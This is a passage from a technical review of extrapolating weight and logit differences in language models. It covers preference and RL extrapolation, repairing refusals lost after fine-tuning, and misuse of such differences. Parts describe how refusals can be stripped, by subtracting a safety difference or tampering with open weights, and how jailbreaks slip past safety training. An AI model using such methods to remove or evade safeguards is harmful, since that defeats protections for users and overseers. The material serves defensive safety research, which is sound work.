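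The researchers tested 12 public models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. For each one, they tried strengths between 1.1 and 1.5 and kept the one whose answers a separate reward model scored highest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges whether a model's answers are better than GPT-4's own, all 12 improved, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Correcting for GPT-4's preference for longer answers reduced the average gain to 2.1 points. For InternLM2 20B, the gain fell from 10.1 points to 2.4. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to have come from longer answers.

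Seven of the 12 models did best at 1.5, the highest strength tested, so an even higher strength might have suited them better. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed, but arithmetic scores were less predictable. On GSM8K, a model based on Llama 3 8B fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, and Tülu 2 70B fell from 62.6% to 59.4%. Two Zephyr models gained 14 and 16 points, but they started at 14% or below, so they may simply have begun to give answers in the expected format.

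ExPO starts from the supervised checkpoint because the reward score fell when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the Mistral 7B base model through its instruction-tuned version. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning does not optimize for human preference, so there is no reason to expect that extrapolating it will produce answers people prefer. In terms of the implicit reward, extrapolating further makes the model resemble its training examples more strongly, which does not necessarily make its answers better. Extrapolating between two separately trained chat models also failed, even when they shared a base model.

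A controlled experiment gives better evidence about undertraining. The researchers ran DPO on one supervised model, Zephyr 7B, with different amounts of the same preference data, and searched for the best strength for each amount. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent. The supervised model scored 8.7%.

| Preference data used | Win rate at strength 1 | Best strength | Win rate at best strength |
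|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 26 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 9 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 1.5 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 1.3 | 20.2 |

Models trained on less data could usefully be extrapolated further. A model trained on a fifth of the data and extrapolated at a strength of 3.5 beat the fully trained model, and did slightly better than the fully trained model with extrapolation. With only 5% of the data, the direction of the difference was too inaccurate for any strength to make up the gap.

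The model trained on 40% gained little, and its answers became much longer after only a small extra step. Zheng and colleagues think it had begun to learn length as a shortcut, because the preferred answers in the data were longer on average (319 tokens versus 277). Training on the 20% sample for more epochs or at a higher learning rate raised the model's score before extrapolation but lowered its best score with extrapolation. Longer training seems to add habits that extrapolation exaggerates.

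### Why Llama peaked near full strength

Cao and colleagues found little reason to go past full strength, which is a strength of 1. They added Llama 3.0's post-training difference to the Llama 3.1 base models at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5. At both 8B and 70B, the scores mostly changed gradually over this range and peaked near 1. They infer that Meta had already trained the models about as far as was useful.

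The Zephyr experiment fits that explanation, since the best strength fell toward 1 as training increased. But the two studies also differ in what they extrapolate. The Llama difference is measured from the base model, so it includes supervised fine-tuning, which ExPO leaves out because extrapolating it did harm. A strength of 1.3 would amplify both the supervised fine-tuning and the preference training, so a benefit from one could cancel a loss from the other.

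The evaluations also differed. The Llama tests mostly have right and wrong answers, while ExPO's main gains were in GPT-4's judgments of answer quality. ExPO's scores on knowledge tests also barely changed. Undertrained preference stages probably explain part of the contrast between the results, but a clean test would extrapolate only the preference stage of a thoroughly post-trained model and use both kinds of measure. This would require supervised checkpoints, which Meta did not release for Llama but which are available for Olmo 3.

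### Doubling a logit shift

Zhu and colleagues tested stronger logit shifts on four models they had trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubling the DPO shift raised Qwen2.5 7B's win rate from 45.5% to 58.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 26.2% to 36.3%. Doubling worked less well on the smaller models. Qwen2.5 1.5B's win rate fell from 15.6% to 9.9%, and although Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 11.6% to 19.8%, its MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation dropped from 6.51 to 5.30 out of 10.

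To avoid running two full models, the researchers also trained a single extra layer with DPO and placed it before the original layers. They ran each input through the model with and without this layer, then scaled the difference between the two sets of logits. With Qwen2.5 7B, this version lost much of its ability to continue a conversation.

| Strength | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
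|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the decline as general and attribute it to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Their other scores do not support this, since the second-turn scores of the other three models do not fall steadily as the strength of the extra layer increases. Doubling the shift from ordinary DPO, trained on the same data, also raised Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn score from 7.80 to 8.28. The loss may therefore have more to do with the extra layer in this particular model than with extrapolation. Even so, anyone who looked only at Arena-Hard and first-turn scores would have chosen a strength of 1.5 or 2 and missed the loss.

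The same researchers also scaled the difference that reinforcement learning made between R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR, and trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to match the result at each strength. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 30.0% before this training, and DeepScaleR scored 37.5%. The trained models scored 41.3% at a strength of 1.5, 37.5% at 2, 31.3% at 5 and 29.6% at 10. The lead over DeepScaleR at 1.5 is nine correct answers out of 240, so it could be chance, but the decline at high strengths is clear.

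Training had shortened DeepScaleR's reasoning, and extrapolation kept shortening its answers after accuracy began to fall. The answers averaged about 12,600 tokens at the start, 8,100 at a strength of 1.5 and 6,000 at 10. Too much strength exaggerates whatever training changed, so it can make answers too short as well as too long.

A negative strength can also be useful. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on short solutions. Setting its strength below 0 then made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reason for longer, and its accuracy rose by nearly 4% on average across three mathematics tests.

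### Predicting later steps of reinforcement learning

Extrapolation can also replace part of a training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the individual weights it tracked moved in nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The paper measured straightness with R², which is 1 if a line fits perfectly and 0 if it explains none of the variation. In the main run, 79% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. The median R² was 0.85, compared with 0.43 for a supervised fine-tuning run.

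They attribute this to noisy rewards. Training rewards every token before a correct final answer, including the mistakes, so much of what the model learns from any one answer is accidental. Over many steps, these accidental effects cancel out, and the patterns common to successful answers accumulate in a steady direction. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² to 0.58, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the gap. The researchers also measured how a layer's output changes when its weights and input both change. The part due to the interaction between the two changes was small, which helps explain why simple addition works over moderate distances.

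To predict the weights at a later step t, they extended the line through two earlier checkpoints:

W_t = W_s + ((t − s)/(u − s)) · (W_u − W_s)

Here s and u are the steps of the earlier and later checkpoints. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the extrapolation reached about step 900, a strength of 3, and then fell. The paper calls this pattern an inverted U and attributes the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

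Extrapolating logits instead of weights beat the standard training run by an average of 1.9 points, or 4.2%, over four tests. However, the standard run scored only 17.9% on the programming test in that comparison, while checkpoints up to step 1,200 scored between 27% and 29% elsewhere in the same paper. Part of the gain may come from the standard run having already begun to deteriorate.

The errors stay smaller if real training resumes periodically. Wang, Liu and colleagues alternated 20 steps of reinforcement learning with 100 extrapolated steps. After 180 real steps, the model matched the AIME 2024 accuracy that the standard run reached after 1,100, which they report as a 6.1-fold speedup. For a higher target of 40%, the best schedule they describe took 900 real steps, a 1.6-fold speedup. Extrapolation seems to speed up training most in its early part.

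### Noise and drift over long distances

A weight difference from a short run contains both steady and random movement, and extrapolation multiplies both. Suppose that after 100 steps a weight has moved 0.010 in a useful direction and 0.003 at random. Applying the difference at a strength of 5 increases these to 0.050 and 0.015. In 500 steps of real training, a random walk would typically have grown by a factor of only √5, to about 0.007.

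In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the random part first. For each table of weights, their method, RELEX, takes the changes at every observed step and uses singular value decomposition to find the one direction that accounts for most of them. Position along this direction grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, with an R² above 0.98 for most tables. RELEX fits a line to these positions, extends it to a later step, and discards movement in every other direction.

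With Qwen3 4B, the researchers observed 75 training steps and extrapolated to step 500, a strength of nearly 7. The extrapolated model scored 85.6% on MATH, while the model trained for the full 500 steps scored 85.5%. Extending the line through two raw checkpoints gave 82.8%, ExPO's formula gave 82.7%, and extrapolating logits gave 79.2%.

Going further was much riskier. The table shows MATH scores (%) for two lengths of observation. The actual training runs lasted 500 steps and had leveled off by then.

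| Model | Base | Full training | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
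| Qwen3 8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

The paper's abstract describes continued improvement up to 20 times beyond the observed steps, such as from 50 steps to 1,000. In these results, all three models did worse at step 1,000 than at step 500 when the researchers observed only 50 steps, and Qwen3 8B ended far below its base model. Observing more steps fixed the problem for the 8B model but made it worse for the 4B model. Wei and colleagues therefore advise testing the choice separately for each model family.

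Almost none of the predictions improved much beyond step 500, where real training had also stopped helping. This supports the undertraining explanation for Zephyr and Llama. A strength of 7 can suit an early checkpoint because it brings the model roughly to where further training would have taken it. By the same reasoning, the best strength for a finished run should be close to 1.

### Extrapolating between two rewards

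The starting point can be a separately trained model instead of an earlier checkpoint. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trains two models on competitive programming from the same supervised checkpoint, using different rewards. The loose reward accepts a program that passes small tests, even if it would be too slow on large ones. The strict reward requires it to pass every test. Subtracting the loose model's weights from the strict model's gives a direction from slow programs toward fast ones. A strength of 0 gives the loose model, and a strength of 1 gives the strict one.

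With a 32B model, the share of hard problems solved barely changed between strengths of −0.5 and 1.5. As the strength increased within that range, fewer programs exceeded the time or memory limit, but more gave wrong answers. Outside that range, the model often ran out of tokens before producing a valid program, and the share solved fell. The safe range was narrower for a 7B model.

At a strength of 2, correct programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems that both solved (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The speedup was 1.30 on problems where the strict model's programs took over a second.

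The solve rate stayed flat, but the set of solved problems changed a lot with strength. Of the hard problems, 24% were solvable at every strength, 47% only at some, and 29% at none. Models at opposite ends of the range shared only about 55% of their solved problems. An average score can therefore stay the same while the model stops solving the particular problems a user cares about.

### Finding a strength in practice

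A small sweep takes little compute compared with training. For a complete post-training difference, strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 cover the range where most published scores peak. For a light preference stage or an early checkpoint, the sweep should go higher. If the best score is at the edge of the range, as it was for seven of the ExPO models, the user should extend the range. Large steps between strengths can miss a sharp drop, such as the 30-point fall in SDAR's GSM8K score between strengths of 2 and 3. Each weight strength requires building a new model, but testing a 7B model takes only one 24 GB GPU.

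The tests should include abilities that the donor's reward ignored, because reinforcement learning can change these greatly even at a strength of 1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Indian company Gnani trained with rewards for checkable tasks. Its mathematics, science and instruction following improved, but the rewards did not require it to reply in the language of the question. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. When it did use the right script, its accuracy roughly doubled, so it had probably kept its ability to read the passages. Someone transferring such a difference should test the language of the replies at every strength. Tests of extrapolated safety training should likewise check for a loss of ordinary helpfulness.

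Answer length, repetition, format errors and the share of answers cut off at the token limit are easy to measure automatically, and they often change before the main score falls. The numbers in the following sweep are invented.

| Strength | Answers preferred by a judge (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Average length (tokens) | Cut off at limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 67 | 400 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 54 | 67 | 450 | 1 |
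| 1.5 | 56 | 63 | 620 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 56 | 55 | 900 | 11 |

A strength of 1.25 is a better choice than 1.5. Raising it to 1.5 gains two points of judge preference, but answers also become much longer, which judges tend to like, and arithmetic gets worse.

Small differences between scores in a sweep may also be noise. If five strengths are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will overstate true performance by about 3.5 points on average, or somewhat less if all five are tested on the same questions. When several strengths score about the same, the one closest to 1 is the safest. Testing it on new questions will give a fairer estimate of how well it works.

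## Restoring refusals and other safety behavior after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on their own data. This can make the model better at its new task but less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data contains nothing harmful. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The share of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench that the model answered harmfully rose from 0% to 30%.

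The damage varies widely. Training the same model to call software tools raised the rate to only 0.8%, and training Gemma 2 2B on reasoning problems did not raise it at all. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

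A developer could mix safety examples into the training data, but companies rarely release the data they used to align their models, and substitutes written by other models may be worse. The developer can instead repair the tuned model with fewer resources by adding a weight difference that points from less safe weights toward safer ones.

### The repair and how to test it

Write A for the weights of the aligned model, meaning the one that still refuses harmful requests, T for its weights after task tuning, and S for the safety difference. The repair is

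repaired weights = T + αS

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, justify this by supposing that task tuning moves the weights in two ways at once:

T = A + D − cS

Here D is the change that the task needs and cS is the accidental loss of safety. Adding αS leaves a loss of (c − α)S, which is zero when α equals c. Nobody can measure c directly, and splitting the change into these two parts is an assumption, so the user has to find a good value of α by testing.

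Suppose fine-tuning moved a model 10 units toward the task and 4 units away from safety. Adding 4 units of a pure safety difference, S, would undo the safety loss and keep all the task training. If S also included 3 units of change against the task, only 7 of the 10 would remain. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain S and how much unwanted change it includes.

A repaired model should be tested on harmful requests, on the task it was fine-tuned for, and on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. The third test is needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, reports refusals of such harmless requests as a separate error rate. Few of the studies below measured this rate.

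### Three sources for the safety difference

One option is to subtract an earlier checkpoint, such as the base model, from the aligned model. This difference includes the effects of all post-training, so adding it to the fine-tuned model changes much more than refusals. A checkpoint from just before safety training would better isolate the effects of that training, but developers do not always publish one.

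Another option is to damage a copy of the aligned model on purpose. The user fine-tunes it on harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracts the damaged copy from the original. Both models can still chat, so most of that ability should cancel and leave mainly the tendency to refuse. A hundred examples can be enough. The drawback is that the user has to collect harmful answers and create an unsafe model. (Subtracting the same difference from an aligned model would remove its refusals, which is one of the misuses discussed in the next section.)

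Merging needs only the two models the developer already has. It interpolates between them by applying the task difference, T − A, at a strength below 1, without separating safety from the task. In the example above, merging at a strength of 0.5 would leave 5 units of task training and 2 units of lost safety.

### RESTA, an early test on Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, RESTA, computes the safety difference using a copy of the model whose safety behavior has been damaged. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five datasets: Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained one model by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then added the safety difference, multiplied by 0.5, to each fine-tuned model and had GPT-4 judge the answers to three sets of harmful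 questions.

On average, RESTA reduced the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, which is about the original model's rate. The 5.1% figure comes from a version that also deletes a random 30% of the task difference and scales up the rest. Without that step, the average was 6.2%.

The repair was less complete on a fourth set of questions, written by the researchers. The LoRA model trained on code gave harmful answers to 46.4% of them before the repair and 20.9% after. When the questions were translated into Vietnamese, the rate for two LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama 2. The repair therefore recovered about 60% of the lost safety in Vietnamese, even though neither the damaged copy nor the task data was designed for that language.

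Bhardwaj and colleagues report that restoring safety lowered task performance by 2.41% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.47% for fully fine-tuned models. These are relative declines, equal to about 0.8 and 0.1 points on the tests. The tests were too small to measure such changes well. The LoRA models' largest relative loss was in programming, where they solved two fewer problems out of 164.

### Merging with the original model

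Farn and colleagues tested merging on three models and four tasks. For each combination of model and task, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on validation data. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. HEx-PHI is a second set of harmful requests, and the medical score measures how closely replies resemble those of real doctors.

| Task | Model | Task score | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI (%) |
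|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Original | 61.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| | Tuned | 67.8 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| | Merged | 69.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Medical | Original | 52.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| | Tuned | 57.1 | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| | Merged | 57.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Programming | Original | 71.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| | Tuned | 74.2 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| | Merged | 75.3 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

In all three tasks, merging removed most of the harmful answers and slightly raised the task score, which suggests that applying these task differences at full strength was too much. Merging also restored much of the instruction following that tuning had damaged, as expected, since it moves all the weights back toward their original values.

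Qwen2.5 7B improved less. After training on reasoning, its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI was 17.9%, and merging lowered it to 12.3%. The original model's rate was 9.1%. After medical training, merging lowered the rate only from 12.4% to 11.1%.

Choosing the strength by task score alone also does not ensure safety. Farn and colleagues tested two merging methods more elaborate than simple merging on the medical Llama model. Both matched or slightly beat simple merging on task scores, but the resulting models gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI 23% and 24% of the time, compared with 4% for simple merging. A developer who can run a safety test should use it when choosing the strength.

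### Keeping only part of the safety difference

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to remove the unwanted part of the safety difference before adding it. They make a damaged copy by training the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and subtract it from the original. Then they run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests that it refuses, record the outputs of each layer, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs vary most. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the repair is

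repaired weights = T + αUUᵀS

Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the part of S that changes a layer's output along those directions and discards the rest. (The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions.)

To choose r for each layer, the researchers calculate each direction's share of the total variation, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ², where σᵢ is the direction's singular value. They add up −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting with the strongest direction, until the sum passes a chosen fraction of the total for all directions. Layers whose outputs vary in many directions therefore keep more of the safety difference.

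The next table compares this method with RESTA on models trained with LoRA to sort news articles or questions by topic. Refusal rates are for AdvBench prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Accuracy: tuned | RESTA | LSSF | Refusals: tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |
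| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 91 | 92 | 92 | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 68 | 63 | 68 | 20 | 94 | 100 |

LSSF matched or beat RESTA on every measure, and did far better on Llama 3.1. The training data apparently included harmful examples, so the tuned models' very low refusal rates are not due to harmless tuning alone. These examples make the test harder than the ones above and different from the problem most developers have.

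A further experiment gives better evidence that the filter removes unwanted changes. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals. The training raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 81% to 92%, but it cut the IFEval score for instruction following from 81.7% to 35.0% and the BigBenchHard score from 68.3% to 20.0%. Adding only the filtered weight change to the original model gave the same 92% refusal rate, with scores of 81.9% on IFEval and 68.5% on BigBenchHard. These general scores show that the model was not refusing everything, but they don't measure how it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

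### Which inputs safety training affects

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why a safety difference can restore refusals with little effect on other behavior. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each instruction combines an operation with an object. Whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the combination, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. They then trained the models to refuse the unsafe combinations and studied the resulting weight change, ΔW, in individual layers.

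Singular value decomposition splits the effect of ΔW on a layer's input a into separate parts:

ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each vᵢ determines how strongly one part of the change responds to the input a, and each uᵢ is the direction that part adds to the layer's output. In a few of the top directions, σᵢ(vᵢ · a) was large for unsafe instructions and close to zero for safe ones, so the change produced by safety training was mostly inactive unless the instruction was unsafe.

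Varying the strength of ΔW supported this account. As the strength rose from 0 to 1 and beyond, the models' internal activity on safe and unsafe instructions moved further apart. Extrapolating past 1, as ExPO does for preference training, made models trained with the weakest of three safety methods substantially more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving their performance on safe instructions.

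By the same formula, doubling the strength of the change adds almost nothing if vᵢ · a is near zero, which limits what extrapolation can do. Successful jailbreaks produced internal activity similar to that of safe instructions, so ΔW barely responded to them. The most effective kind of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO.

Most of this evidence comes from the artificial language. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they compared base models with chat models. Those differences include all of Meta's post-training, so the Llama results do not isolate the effects of safety training.

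### The dispute over a separate safety subspace

A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect or restore it without changing anything else. Zhou and colleagues report finding one that is stable during fine-tuning and "isolated from the model's general capabilities". Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and did not find one.

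The top directions of the weight difference between an aligned model and its base model seem to be directions in which any training has a large effect. In one experiment, aligned models were fine-tuned on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and only the part of each new weight change that lay in that model's top directions was kept. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics and more of the increase in harmfulness than keeping the part that lay in random directions.

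Next, the researchers tried to filter harm out of a mixed training set of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Training Qwen2.5 3B on the mixture raised its GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harm score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. One filtered version had a harm score of 1.69 and an accuracy of 65%, so it lost a little over half of the added harm but also two-thirds of the accuracy gain.

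They then looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights by measuring how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. The measure is

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w)

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the main directions of the two changes, and kᵥ and k_w are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite ways, so a separate safety subspace should show up as a large overlap between them. But harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. When the researchers replaced the developers' alignment with their own training on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics.

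These results are a problem for any method that filters by direction. If the directions involved in safety are also involved in other learning, removing them from a task difference will also remove task skill, and adding a safety difference along them may interfere with the task. LSSF is less vulnerable than most because it filters the safety difference and leaves the task difference intact. It also chooses its directions from the model's activity on harmful requests, while Ponkshe and colleagues chose theirs differently. Its good task scores show that one filtered change did little damage, but not that the directions affect only safety.

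The findings of Jain and colleagues and of Ponkshe and colleagues can both be true, because a weight change could respond mainly to harmful requests and still write to directions that many skills share. Jain and colleagues measured which inputs activate the change, which depends on the vᵢ in the formula above. The filter in Ponkshe and colleagues' study, as its equations are written, selects by what a layer adds to its output, which corresponds to the uᵢ.

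Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the main directions overlapped there too. This is consistent with the separate clusters that Jain and colleagues saw, because two groups of points can spread across the same plane and still lie in different parts of it.

### How repair could work without one

Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless examples overrides refusals without erasing them. They applied a model's output step to its internal state after each layer to see which words it favored at that point. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, harmful requests still raised the logits of refusal words through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without changing any weights, and further training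 on a few safety examples restored refusals.

If so, a repair only has to make refusal more likely than compliance again. Suppose that, for a harmful request, an aligned model gives a refusal a logit of 5 and a compliant opening a logit of 2. After tuning, the refusal's logit is still 5 but the compliant opening's is 6, so the model complies. If the logits change in proportion to the weights, merging at a strength of 0.5 gives 5 and 4, and the model refuses again. Such a change can preserve much of the task training, which would explain how merging removed nearly all the harmful answers from the medical Llama model without lowering its task score.

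This explanation can hold even if safety has no separate directions. It is also consistent with an overly strong repair causing problems through shared directions, which may be what happened to RESTA on Llama 3.1. Guo and colleagues think refusals depend on relatively few directions, mostly in the last layers, so they don't fully agree with Ponkshe and colleagues. But a surviving refusal signal would make repair easy whether or not safety has separate directions.

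### Repair afterward or protection during tuning

*TRACE* (2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after task tuning, and puts RESTA in the last group. The choice often depends on which checkpoints and data the user has. As Seth and colleagues explain, repairing a model with weight arithmetic requires the tuned model and reference checkpoints, and takes seconds. Protection during tuning requires the original task data and replaces the normal training run, which can take hours. Someone who has downloaded a tuned model can usually only repair it.

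A developer who still controls the training may do better to protect safety behavior during fine-tuning than to restore it afterward. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes WSR-Tune, which rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates based on the model's activity on safety examples. It then freezes the coordinates that matter most for refusals, typically 10% of the total, and trains the rest. The table compares WSR-Tune with RESTA after mathematics training. Attack success is the average over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and all figures are percentages.

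| Model | Attack success: ordinary tuning | RESTA | WSR-Tune | Task accuracy: ordinary tuning | RESTA | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.0 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.7 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
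| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 57.9 | 70.8 |

WSR-Tune had higher task accuracy than RESTA on all six models and lower attack success on four. RESTA was slightly safer on Qwen and Gemma, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12 points. It also did not make Llama 2 13B safer, so its success on the 7B version in 2024 did not carry over even to a larger model from the same family.

Kim and colleagues present the new coordinates as a way to address the finding that safety and other learning are entangled, but their evidence for this is mixed. On Llama 2 7B Chat, freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates already reduced attack success to 9.2%, with slightly higher task accuracy than WSR-Tune. The new coordinates made more difference on a Llama 2 7B model with separate safety training, where freezing 10% of the weights left attack success at 34.0% in the ordinary coordinates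 and 14.7% in the new ones.

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) protects the model's safety during fine-tuning and also trains the model to be safer. Every 16 steps, it estimates which weight changes would make the model's answers safer and applies a small one. In the steps between, it weakens the parts of the task update that work against safety. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training to classify news raised attack success from 24.0% to 39.0%, while ASCENT lowered it to 2.5% and gave slightly higher task accuracy. The main comparison includes four other protective methods but not RESTA or merging.

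The 16-step interval comes from measuring how the gradient direction that would most improve safety changes during training. The direction gradually turned away from the one measured earlier, and 16 steps was the longest interval tested at which their similarity stayed above 0.8 for every model and task. Zhou and colleagues reported a stable safety subspace, but they derived it from the model's activity rather than this gradient, so the two findings could both hold. If the best direction does keep turning, a safety difference computed from the original aligned model may repair a lightly tuned model better than a heavily tuned one.

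A user can also restore refusals without changing the tuned model's weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small network for each tuned model, based on how tuning changed the model's internal activity. The network runs alongside the model so that harmful prompts get a refusal. On tuned versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, it cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of the tuned model's on average.

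## Misuse of transferred differences and the defenses against it

Published work has found that transferred differences, including the logit shift of a small model, can weaken a larger model's refusals. This matters most to developers who publish weights, since anyone can do arithmetic on them, and to companies whose services return detailed token probabilities, since outsiders can combine these with the outputs of other models. People who use a difference made by someone else also risk adding behavior that its maker trained into it without their knowledge.

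### How much risk transfer adds

If someone can cancel a model's safety training and leave its abilities intact, that training is weak protection once the weights are public, because the knowledge behind a refused answer is still in the model. A company that runs its own model can also filter requests and ban abusive users. But as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone who downloads a model can switch such filters off, and the developer can't take the release back. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

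One reply is that ordinary fine-tuning already does the same damage cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that raised its score most. Smaller trials on a 32B and a 70B model gave similar results, so larger models seem no safer.

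Transfer probably adds little risk for open models. It saves an attacker a training run, but the attacker could also download a model that someone else has already retrained. This argument is weaker for a company that keeps its weights private, because outsiders can retrain its model only if the company sells that service. Detailed probabilities from the model could let outsiders get around this limit, but the company can stop returning them at any time.

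### Training that resists later changes

Some developers try to train refusals that survive later fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with such defenses. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, helped most. It lowered the worst-case harm score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Answers in the wrong format account for 8 points of that loss, and incorrect answers account for the rest.

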